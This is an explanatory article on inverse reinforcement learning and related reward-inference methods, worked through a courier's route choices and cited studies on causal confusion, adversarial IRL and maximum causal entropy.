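# Inferring human values from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design and acting on an uncertain reward

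## The problem and its basic terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that scores how good each state, action or outcome is, and a machine learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. IRL starts with behaviour and infers the reward function from it. This is useful because good reward functions are hard to write. Chess is an easy case, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but there is no obvious formula for scoring how well an egg is scrambled, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on robots.

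The person whose behaviour serves as evidence is the demonstrator. The machine that infers a reward from that behaviour, and then acts on it, is the agent. (Many papers use "expert" and "learner" for the same pair.)

### A courier, a path and a road

A courier delivers parcels on foot. On most trips she can take either a short path over grass or a longer paved road, and her delivery records show which one she took. She usually takes the road if it adds less than 8 minutes and the path if it adds more. An agent that plans routes for her would benefit from knowing why she will walk up to 8 extra minutes to avoid the path. The records don't separate her dislike of grass from her dislike of unlit routes, because every grass path in them is unlit and every road has street lamps.

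Most work on IRL describes a situation like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of someone who makes a sequence of choices under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- The states, s, are the situations she can be in: where she stands and which address comes next.
- The actions, a, are what she can do in a state, here "take the path" or "take the road".
- The transition model, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′. Either route ends at the customer's door, and chance then decides which address follows. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on how she got there.
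- The reward function, r(s, a), might give −1 for each minute of walking and a further −8 for using the path.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step that it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

With this reward, a 10-minute path scores −18 and a 15-minute road scores −15, so she should take the road. If roadworks increase the road trip to 20 minutes, she should take the path.

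A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the total future reward that she can expect from a state if she follows the policy from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The best achievable value, V\*, satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

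V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ].

The expression in square brackets is the action-value, Q\*(s, a), which is the total discounted reward she gets from taking action a now and choosing optimally afterwards. It can rank the actions differently from the immediate reward. Suppose that the path comes out 2 minutes from her next and last address and the road comes out 12 minutes from it, with γ = 0.9 and only ordinary walking left to do. The path is now worth −18 − 1.8 = −19.8 and the road −15 − 10.8 = −25.8. She takes the path, though she dislikes it as much as before. An observer who looked at one leg at a time would conclude that the path does not bother her. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that the fundamental difficulty of IRL is separating immediate from future rewards.

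"Value function" also has a looser sense, which causes some confusion. People who write about "the human value function" usually mean what humans care about, which in the terms above is the reward. If the town builds a footbridge, the value of standing at a given junction may rise overnight, while the courier's reward function stays the same.

Inverse reinforcement learning, as described in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), starts with an MDP whose reward function is missing and a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The task is to find the reward function that best explains the trajectories. Judging which reward function explains them best requires some account of how rewards turn into actions.

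### Observation and intervention

The courier's records are observations of what happened when she chose for her own reasons. An agent that plans her routes will instead intervene, which means setting a variable by acting on it. P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among the cases in which x happened to hold, can be very different from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone makes x hold.

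Suppose the records cover 100 deliveries, 25 to far addresses and 75 to near ones. For far addresses the road usually adds more than 8 minutes, so she took the path on 20 of the 25 trips. For near addresses she took it on 5 of the 75. Far parcels are often late whichever way she goes. Of the 20 that went by the path, 10 were late, and all 5 that went by road were late. Of the near parcels, none of the 5 that went by the path was late, and 7 of the 70 that went by road were.

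An agent that ranked the routes by how often their parcels were late would choose the road, which is the worse route. P(late | path) is 10 out of 25, or 40%, and P(late | road) is 12 out of 75, or 16%. But if the agent sent every parcel by the path, the far quarter would be late half the time and the near three quarters would never be late, so P(late | do(path)) is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0 = 12.5%. If it sent every parcel by road, the far quarter would always be late and the near three quarters would be late 10% of the time, so P(late | do(road)) is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 32.5%.

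Distance is a confounder in this example because it influences both the action she takes and the outcome. The correction works because the records include distance and, by assumption, nothing else influences both. If the records left distance out, no number of further deliveries of the same kind would help.

Confounding can also affect the relationship between a feature of the options and a person's judgement of them. Suppose the courier minds the dark, not the grass. Darkness is then a causal feature, because it makes the trip worse for her, while grass is a correlate that only accompanies darkness in the data. The paths are grassy because they cross the park and dark because the park has no street lamps, so the park influences both the grass underfoot and her judgement of the route.

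In the records, P(avoids | grass) and P(avoids | unlit) are equal because both count the same trips. An intervention, such as putting lamps along the path, would separate the two features. If she minded the dark, she would now take the path even where the road is only a minute longer. If she minded the grass, perhaps because of wet shoes, she would still walk up to 8 extra minutes to avoid it. The existing records fit either explanation, or any split of the 8 minutes between the two features, equally well.

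### Where the problem comes from

Economists call the inference of preferences from choices revealed preference. They mostly apply it to one-off decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences of decisions, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. In 1973 Daniel McFadden worked out a statistical version based on random utility, in which people choose the option that is best for them, but their choices look partly random because the observer can't see everything that makes it best. John Rust extended this to repeated decisions in 1987. His case, which the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* retell, was Harold Zurcher, who ran a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine or pay a large sum to replace it. Economists want to know the reward so that they can predict how people would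 respond to an untried policy and whether it would leave them better off. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been high for so long that past variation offers little guide to the effect of a cut. One group of economists estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would respond to a lower one. In control theory, as Cao and colleagues recount, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an optimal controller's behaviour is enough to recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function that it minimises.

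In machine learning the problem dates from a short 1998 paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who hoped, among other things, for computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) names two uses, learning a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Engineers mostly took up the first. One group inferred a pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which is close to the courier's case, is a model with 360 million parameters that infers route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Russell later proposed a far more ambitious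 use of IRL, as a way for machines to learn human values. Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same mathematics, which they called inverse planning, while trying to explain how people understand one another. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), 43 people watched others choose between slot machines that paid out in food, but could not see the prizes. They then played the same machines themselves. A model in which they inferred the hidden prizes fitted their choices better than one in which they copied the person they had watched, including when that person's tastes differed from their own. However, the watchers knew those tastes in advance, while the agent in the courier's case has the harder job of inferring them.

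### Kinds of evidence and their behaviour models

All of these fields need a behaviour model, meaning an assumed link from a person's reward and beliefs to what the person does. The simplest is perfect rationality, under which the courier always takes the better route. A single odd trip would then contradict the reward that fits all her other trips. The usual repair is noisy rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

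P(option c) is proportional to exp(β × reward of c).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If the courier again chooses between the 10-minute path and the 15-minute road, with rewards of −18 and −15, she takes the road about 82% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 99.8% at β = 2. When the road is 8 minutes longer than the path, the two rewards are equal and she takes each route half the time, whatever β is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes this model as the standard model of human decision-making for learning rewards from people's preferences, though it proposes to stop treating β as one fixed number.

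The formula is incomplete without the set of options the person was choosing among. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) put very different kinds of evidence into one form by specifying a choice set and a "grounding" for each kind. The choice set contains everything the person could have done, and the grounding maps each option to the behaviour that the reward function scores.

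For a demonstration, such as one of the courier's recorded trips, the choice set is every route that she could have walked. The agent has to guess which routes those were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If the agent's map has a footbridge that she has never heard of, her failure to use it will look like a dislike of bridges. For a pairwise comparison, the choice set is just the two routes she was shown, so the agent doesn't have to guess, but each answer usually carries less information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a robot has to get past a rug. If both routes in a comparison reach the goal, the robot learns nothing about how much the person cares about the goal. It can learn about this from a demonstration, because the person could also have walked somewhere else entirely. *Causally Robust Reward Learning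 from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) pairs people's comparisons with their reasons. A courier who adds "too dark" gives the agent a reason that it could not get from her route alone.

A written reward function is also evidence, and it needs its own model. If a dispatcher writes "minus one point per minute", the choice set is all the reward functions the dispatcher might have written, and the grounding is the behaviour that each would produce. The model assumes that the dispatcher is more likely to write a rule if the resulting behaviour is good according to what the dispatcher actually values. Inverse reward design (IRD) develops this approach.

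Current work still models each type of feedback separately, even when it combines the evidence. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns a reward from several types of feedback, simulates demonstrations and comparisons with a separate β for each. It uses a third model for people who stop the machine midway, in which the chance of a stop depends on the regret so far, meaning how much reward the machine has lost compared with the best it could have done. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the framework of Jeon and colleagues for both demonstrations and comparisons, but with a different choice set for each.

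An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a choice if it assumes the wrong set of options. Suppose an app offers the courier only two grass paths, and she taps the shorter one. Her choice between them shows that she prefers less walking to more. But an agent that treated the choice as a demonstration, as if she could have taken any road in town, would see evidence that she does not mind grass or the dark.

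## Why infer a reward instead of copying choices

An agent could plan the courier's routes without inferring any reward. It could learn from her records which way she goes in each situation and then do the same. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning. Its plainest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the person's action from the current state. Copying takes less work than IRL and needs no behaviour model. The case for inferring a reward anyway is an argument about what happens when circumstances change, and it has four premises:

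1. Behaviour results from a reward, beliefs and an environment. The courier takes the road because she dislikes the path, because she thinks the road is only 5 minutes longer, and because both routes are open.
2. The reward stays the same when the environment changes.
3. The agent can separate the reward from the beliefs and the environment.
4. The agent knows what its own actions cause, including in the changed environment.

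If all four are true, the agent can choose well in situations the data do not contain. It keeps the old reward, adds the new facts and recalculates the best action.

Suppose the courier has always taken the road to one address, a 15-minute trip, although the path takes 10. Roadworks then lengthen the road trip to 22 minutes. A policy that copied her past choices for this address still takes the road. A planner that uses her reward, which is −1 per minute and −8 for using the path, scores the road at −22 and the path at −18, so it takes the path. She walks 12 minutes less, and avoiding the path is worth 8 minutes to her, so she gains the equivalent of 4 minutes.

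How badly a copy does here depends on what it copied. If the agent had learned her choices as a function of the extra minutes, and the records included some detours of more than 8 minutes, the copy would have switched to the path too. The planner's advantage is in situations that don't closely resemble any in the records.

A correct reward does not ensure that an agent chooses actions by their causal effects, so the argument needs premise 4. The reward ranks outcomes, but the transition model gives the probability that an action leads to each outcome. If an agent's reward correctly counts only late parcels, but its transition model uses how often parcels were late on each route in the courier's records, the agent would still send everything by road, the worse route. It would be using P(late | path) where it needed P(late | do(path)).

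Premise 3 is difficult too, because behaviour depends on both rewards and beliefs. A courier who avoids the path may dislike it, or may wrongly think it floods. Economists usually handle this by assuming one and inferring the other. Many assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and infer the reward. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players that instead assumed a server's reward is winning the game, and inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. Even when beliefs are fixed, several rewards can explain the same choices equally well.

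### The same argument in economics

Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976. A reduced-form model summarises how people behaved in the past, while a structural model infers the preferences and beliefs behind that behaviour. Lucas argued that structural models are better at predicting the effect of a new policy, because people change their plans when the rules change and a summary of their past behaviour can then mislead. Rawat and Rust compare reduced-form models to imitation learning and structural models to IRL.

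Their example is a study of the Danish car tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) modelled how people own and trade cars and computed where the whole market would settle under other tax rates. According to their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A reduced-form model could not have shown that most citizens would be better off, because it has no measure of how well off anyone is.

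Rawat and Rust compare such work to crash-testing a policy on a computer. The comparison is fair as long as the model resembles what it simulates. The Danish results describe a simulated reform, and they depend on Danes' tastes staying the same when the tax changes (premise 2) and on the model correctly predicting how the market responds (premise 4). Rawat and Rust accept that, where past policies have varied enough, a reduced-form model can make some of these predictions without inferring any preferences.

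### How copying fails

Copying fails at the roadworks because the situation is new, but it can also fail in ordinary situations if the model treats an effect of the driver's choice as its cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two driving models that learn from the same human driver. One is given a view of the road and the dashboard, and the other is given only the road. The model given only the road drives well. The other model's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light is an excellent predictor of braking in the recordings, this model learns to brake when the light is on. On a real road the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model has no signal to start braking.

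To test this, de Haan's team trained imitators on five simulated control tasks, three of them Atari games. Some were also given the previous action as input. All of them predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings kept back from training. But when they had to act on their own, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results by another group, who had trained models to drive in a realistic video game. The model given the car's recent track predicted the recorded driving better, but it covered only about half the distance of the model without it and had 6.5 collisions on average, against 3.4.

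To fix this, they trained a network that could imitate the expert while ignoring any chosen set of inputs, then used interventions to find which inputs it should ignore. The agent could either ask the expert what to do in states where the candidate policies disagreed, or run the candidates and see which earned the most reward. Running them gave better final scores, and asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. The more successful fix therefore relied on a reward signal, which pure copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

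Later methods need less feedback. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the most common source of confusion, the previous action, using only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find misleading inputs by varying the system's starting state, with no reward and no questions to the expert, though they tested this only on two simple control systems. Causal confusion is a weaker argument for IRL than it first appears, since an agent can sometimes overcome it and still learn by copying. Such an agent brakes for pedestrians and ignores the dashboard, but it still has no way to handle a 12-minute detour if every detour in the records was short.

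A different failure occurs when the demonstrator had information that the agent lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, whichever one it picked.

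The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the prize's location caused that choice. The model's own choice has no such cause, so it should count as an intervention, and after do(box 1) the chance of a prize is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating the model's own choice as evidence a self-delusion. Inferring that the expert wanted the prize would not correct this mistake, because a planner with the correct reward that made it would overestimate its chance of winning by just as much. The problem therefore falls under premise 4.

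The mistake can compound over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in their model picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that counts its own choices as if the expert had made them multiplies the odds that a machine is the best one by 6 each time it picks that machine. If the machine then pays nothing, the imitator divides those odds by 3, so they still double after a losing pull. In three runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled on a wrong machine twice. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions, and so learned only from the payouts, found the best machine in all three runs. Six short runs only illustrate the point, but the arithmetic applies to any run of this game.

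A language model can make the same mistake when it predicts the next sentence from text that includes its own earlier sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that wrongly says cheeseburgers are available and later treats that statement as evidence about the menu. They expect the effect to be negligible where the rest of the input reveals the hidden facts well enough. They propose training the agent with an expert who indicates at each point what it should have done. Recordings cannot provide this feedback because they don't cover situations that arise only from the agent's own mistakes. In 2021 they called imitation from recordings alone an open problem.

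All these experiments predate today's large models and used small networks or toy problems. They show how copying can go wrong, but not how often it does in current systems.

### A learned reward in a changed body

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an inferred reward still works after a change that makes copied behaviour fail. They collected demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, running forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. The old gait no longer worked, so the ant had to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs to move forwards.

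| What the damaged ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |
| New policy, trained on a reward from an older IRL method | −43.4 |
| New policy, trained on the reward from Fu and colleagues' method | 130.3 |
| New policy, trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy did not move the ant forwards at all, while the reward that Fu and colleagues inferred made it crawl. That reward still performed well below the true one, and the reward from the older method did little better than copying. So inferring some reward that fits the demonstrations is not enough.

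The difference came partly from a better algorithm and partly from a restriction on the reward, which Fu and colleagues allowed to depend only on the robot's state and not on its action. In another test, they moved a wall in a small maze between training and use. Rewards that could depend on actions had encoded the expert's route, so the agent headed for a passage that was now blocked. It reliably reached the goal only with the state-only reward from their method. Fu and colleagues also proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected, then a state-only reward that explains optimal behaviour must equal the true reward up to a constant. It will therefore give the right behaviour under any transition model.

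Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the assumption behind the restriction is wrong or unhelpful. On a simulated half-cheetah whose body never changed, the state-only reward scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840. IRL also had no advantage over copying when nothing changed. On the healthy ant, a copied policy scored 1,359 and the unrestricted IRL method 1,239.

We can also learn only so much about people from the ant experiment. The robot learned its new gait by trial and error in its damaged body, so it could find out what any action would cause by trying it in the simulator. This satisfied Premise 4 automatically. An agent that plans on behalf of a person usually has much less opportunity to practise.

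### Do preferences stay the same?

In the ant experiment, premise 2 was true because the programmers held the reward fixed. People's rewards may change with circumstances. The courier might mind the path when she is alone but not when a colleague walks with her, or mind it more after reading about a robbery.

One reply is to include the context in the state. "The path, alone" and "the path, with a colleague" then become different situations with different rewards, and the reward function that covers both never changes. Rawat and Rust describe a modest version of this, in which the state includes passing influences on a person's preferences that she can see and the observer can't. But this reply can account for any apparent change in the reward by giving each new context its own entry in the function, and an agent that has only seen her walk alone then knows nothing about the path in company.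 Premise 2 was supposed to let the reward carry over to new situations. That requires the reward to consist of a fairly small number of features, such as minutes and darkness, whose weights stay the same across contexts.

The robbery calls for a different reply, because it may have changed her beliefs rather than her reward, as premise 1 allows. She may value her safety as much as before but think that the path has become more dangerous. If the agent attributes her change in behaviour to a change in her reward, it will keep her off the path even after she learns that the police have caught the robber.

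Adaptation is harder to explain away. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they adjust to what people can have or have become used to. Suppose the courier gets used to the path after 60 trips, and her penalty for using it falls from 8 minutes to 3. With a 10-minute path and a 15-minute road, the path scores −18 against −15 before the change, and −13 against −15 after it. An agent that makes her take the path loses her 3 points a trip for 60 trips, or 180 points. It then gains her 2 points a trip and makes up the loss after another 90 trips. Judged by her reward before the change, however, every trip by the path loses her 3 points, so the agent should never make her take it.

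The state could also include the courier's tastes, with their own transition probabilities. The agent could then predict how her tastes will change, but it would still need to know whether to score later trips by her present tastes or her future ones. Her behaviour can't settle that, because a courier who has discovered that the path is pleasant may make the same choices as one who has stopped hoping for anything better.

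A more modest defence of premise 2 is that it only has to hold for as long as the agent relies on it. Tastes that drift over years are stable enough for three weeks of roadworks. The Danish simulation requires a stronger assumption, because cheaper cars might eventually change how much people want to own one. The defence is weakest for an agent that makes choices for someone over many years, since its decisions help determine what that person gets used to.

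### What the data leave open about causes

Premise 4 requires a transition model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) notes that randomised experiments are the most effective way to learn causal effects, but they are often too expensive or unethical. Recorded behaviour can replace them only under certain assumptions, commonly that no hidden variable influences both the action and the outcome, and that people sometimes take each action in every kind of situation. For example, a courier who never uses the path in snow leaves no evidence about how long it takes in snow.

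Knowing exactly what each action caused in the past may not be enough to predict an AI system's choices in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their setup, an observer sees the system's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, so there is no reward left to infer. The system always chooses what is best according to its own causal model of the world, and that model is correct about the effect of every decision in the environment observed so far. The observer doesn't know what else the model contains.

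In Bellot and colleagues' example, the system chooses between treatments A and B, and blood pressure also affects how patients do. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that give the same probabilities for the existing data. In one, A succeeds with 20% of the new patients and B with 80%. In the other, A succeeds with 80% and B with 40%. The observer cannot tell which model the system uses, so it cannot predict which treatment the system will choose.

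Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. Let utility run from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of past patients who already had the blood pressure in question. In the simplest case, where the treatment does not affect p and there is no other information about the patient, the observer can be sure that the system will not choose A if

p × (average utility of B among those patients) > p × (average utility of A among those patients) + (1 − p).

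The second drug moves the remaining patients, a share of 1 − p, to a blood pressure they did not have before, and the data don't show how they will respond. For these patients, the left side assumes the worst for B, a utility of 0, and the right side assumes the best for A, a utility of 1. In the example, p is 0.4, and among those patients B always succeeds and A succeeds half the time. B's worst case is 0.4 and A's best case is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot exclude A. With the same success rates and p = 0.9, B's worst case would be 0.9 and A's best case 0.55, so the observer could exclude A. A new situation is predictable to the extent that it was already common in the old data.

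When the inequality fails for every alternative, more data from the same environment will not help, because two models can always fit the data and imply different choices. Observing the system in several environments, where experimenters have fixed some of the variables, narrows the range. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The range also widens if the system pursues a proxy for the utility that the observer sees. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to that utility, the data again cannot rule out any decision.

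Bellot and colleagues consider a system whose model of the world is hidden, but their example poses just as much difficulty for a planner. Either of the two models could be true of the patients. An agent that has the right reward and knows exactly how often each treatment worked in the old population still can't tell from those data which treatment to give patients on the second drug. It would have to learn how blood pressure and treatment act together, either from an experiment or from existing medical knowledge.

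## How a reward is computed from observed choices

Premise 3 is that the agent can separate the reward from the demonstrator's beliefs and the environment. If the agent knows what each action causes, and the demonstrator's beliefs about this are correct, the agent only has to calculate which reward best accounts for the recorded choices.

The courier's records can show how each method computes a reward from choices. She took the road on 80 of the 100 trips where it added 4 minutes, and on 50 of the 100 trips where it added 8 minutes. The unknown is c, the number of extra minutes she would walk to avoid using the path once.

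### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's paper from 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts by treating the demonstrator as perfectly rational. If the reward depends only on the state, she earns the same immediate reward whatever she does there, so only the consequences of her action matter. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the resulting condition from Bellman's equation. A policy π is optimal if, for every state s and action a,

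Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′).

For a given policy and transition model, V^π is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each inequality is linear in those rewards. Linear programming, a fast standard method for problems with linear constraints, can then search among the rewards that satisfy every inequality.

Many different rewards can explain the same observed behaviour. For example, if every state has a reward of 0, every policy is optimal, so that reward explains any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that gives the largest gap between the value of the demonstrator's actions and the value of the next-best ones. Because doubling every reward doubles the gap, the method also needs an upper limit on rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this limit, along with an optional penalty that keeps most rewards at zero.

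If the courier always took the road when it added 4 minutes and always took the path when the road added 12, any c between 4 and 12 would explain her choices. Making the smaller of c's distances from 4 and 12 as large as possible gives c = 8, but her choices fit 5 or 11 equally well.

Her actual records are a worse problem for this method. When the road added 4 minutes, she sometimes took each route, which a perfectly rational person would do only if c were exactly 4. When it added 8 minutes, she again took both, which requires c to be exactly 8. The only reward that makes all these choices rational is one in which she cares about neither the minutes nor the path.

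Later margin methods allowed some violations of the margin. One from 2006 required a wider margin over behaviour that differed more from the demonstration. Rawat and Rust recount that Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected to the whole approach in 2010. They argued that real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the demonstrator cared about, so there is no reason to expect the demonstration to score higher than every alternative by a clear margin.

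### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for good performance instead of an explanation of each choice. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then

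w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ].

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature counts, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. If the agent's feature counts equal the demonstrator's, both earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. The agent can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without knowing what the demonstrator wants.

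The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin of more than ε. The agent can then draw a policy from the list at random before each run, so that its average feature counts come within ε of the demonstrator's.

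Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds. They also proved that, with k features, a sample of

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories is enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least 1 − δ. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 175,000 trajectories. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer may well be enough.

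In the courier's case, the agent can match her behaviour without settling on a value of c. Before each trip, it could randomly draw one of three rules: always take the road (probability 0.5), always take the path (0.2), or take the road when it adds 4 minutes and the path when it adds 8 (0.3). On average, this reproduces her totals of 80 road trips in the first hundred and 50 in the second. But "always take the road" is best only if c is at least 8, and "always take the path" only if c is at most 4, so no value of c makes both best. If roadworks change the routes, the agent has no single reward from which to calculate a new plan. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

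### Noisy rationality and Bayesian IRL

Probabilistic methods get a single value of c from these records by assuming noisy rationality. For sequences of decisions, the formula is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum covers every action a′ available in state s. This is the earlier formula with the action-value Q in place of the immediate reward.

To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each of the courier's trips as a separate choice, so that Q is just the reward of the trip. Let each minute count as −1 and using the path as −c. If the road adds d minutes, the odds that she takes it are

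P(road) / P(path) = exp(β(c − d)).

At d = 8 she takes each route half the time, so the odds are 1 and c = 8. At d = 4 the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so exp(4β) = 4 and β = (ln 4)/4 ≈ 0.347. For a 6-minute detour, the model then predicts odds of exp(2 × 0.347) = 2, so she would take the road 67% of the time. For a 12-minute detour, it predicts 20%.

The records determine β times the cost of a minute, which is 0.347, and the cost of the path relative to a minute, which is 8. They don't determine β by itself, because if each minute cost her 2 units and the path cost 16, halving β would give the same probabilities. With two unknowns and two observed percentages, the model was bound to fit. The prediction for 6-minute detours is a real test, because if she took the road on 90 of 100 such trips, something would be wrong with the model.

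Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the method starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that reward, calculated with the noisy-rationality formula. The result is a posterior over rewards. When there are too many rewards to list, a sampling procedure draws them in proportion to their posterior probability.

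Suppose the only candidates are c = 6, 8 and 10, the agent starts by giving them equal probability, and β is known. After 20 trips, 10 at each detour and with choices in the same proportions as before, it gives these values probabilities of 20%, 57% and 23%. After all 200 trips, it gives more than 99.9% to c = 8. This certainty depends on the model being correct and on the true value being among the three candidates.

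Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method finds the most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. The method's preference for simple rewards is therefore an assumption about the demonstrator.

The full posterior takes a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that Bayesian IRL had so far worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with finitely many states.

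It also handles sequences of choices inconsistently. Ramachandran and Amir used Q\*, which is calculated as if every later choice will be perfect, although those choices are noisy in their model too. Rawat and Rust point out that this favours routes with fewer branches. Suppose the courier has three equally good routes: a road, and two paths that split just inside the park gate. At the first junction, the road and the gate have the same Q\*, so each has a probability of one half. The two paths then share the gate's half, so the road ends up with a probability of 50% and each path with 25%.

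### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 by returning to feature counts. Many policies can match the demonstrator's counts, and they chose the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures unpredictability: it is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. Choosing the highest-entropy policy means assuming nothing about the behaviour beyond what the counts require. Maximum causal entropy IRL finds the policy that maximises

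H(π) = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], subject to μ(π) = the demonstrator's feature counts.

"Causal" means that each action can depend on past but not future states, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains in extending the method to large populations of interacting agents. Ziebart's earlier version (2008) maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that this adds the environment's randomness to that of the choices, which biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes.

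For example, suppose that two routes have the same features on average, but one crosses a drawbridge that is up half the time. The 2008 version predicts that the courier will take the drawbridge route two thirds of the time, because it has more possible outcomes. The causal version predicts one half, because it removes what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the "bonus entropy" of the environment. The two versions agree if every action has only one possible outcome.

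The usual way to solve a problem with constraints is to attach a price to breaking each one, then adjust the prices until all the constraints hold. Here each feature has one price, and these prices turn out to be the weights of a reward function. The resulting policy is noisily rational for that reward, with values that satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

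V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

The soft Bellman equation replaces the ordinary equation's maximum over action values with a smoothed maximum, which is a little higher because every available action adds to it. If the courier chooses between a 10-minute path worth −18 and a 16-minute road worth −16, the soft value at β = 0.347 is about −14.8, or 1.2 minutes better than the road alone. The difference disappears as β grows.

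In the park example, the two paths raise the soft value of the gate just enough to give each of the three routes a probability of one third. This is sensible if the routes really differ. But if the two paths only go round opposite sides of the same pond, having both should not double the odds that she enters the park.

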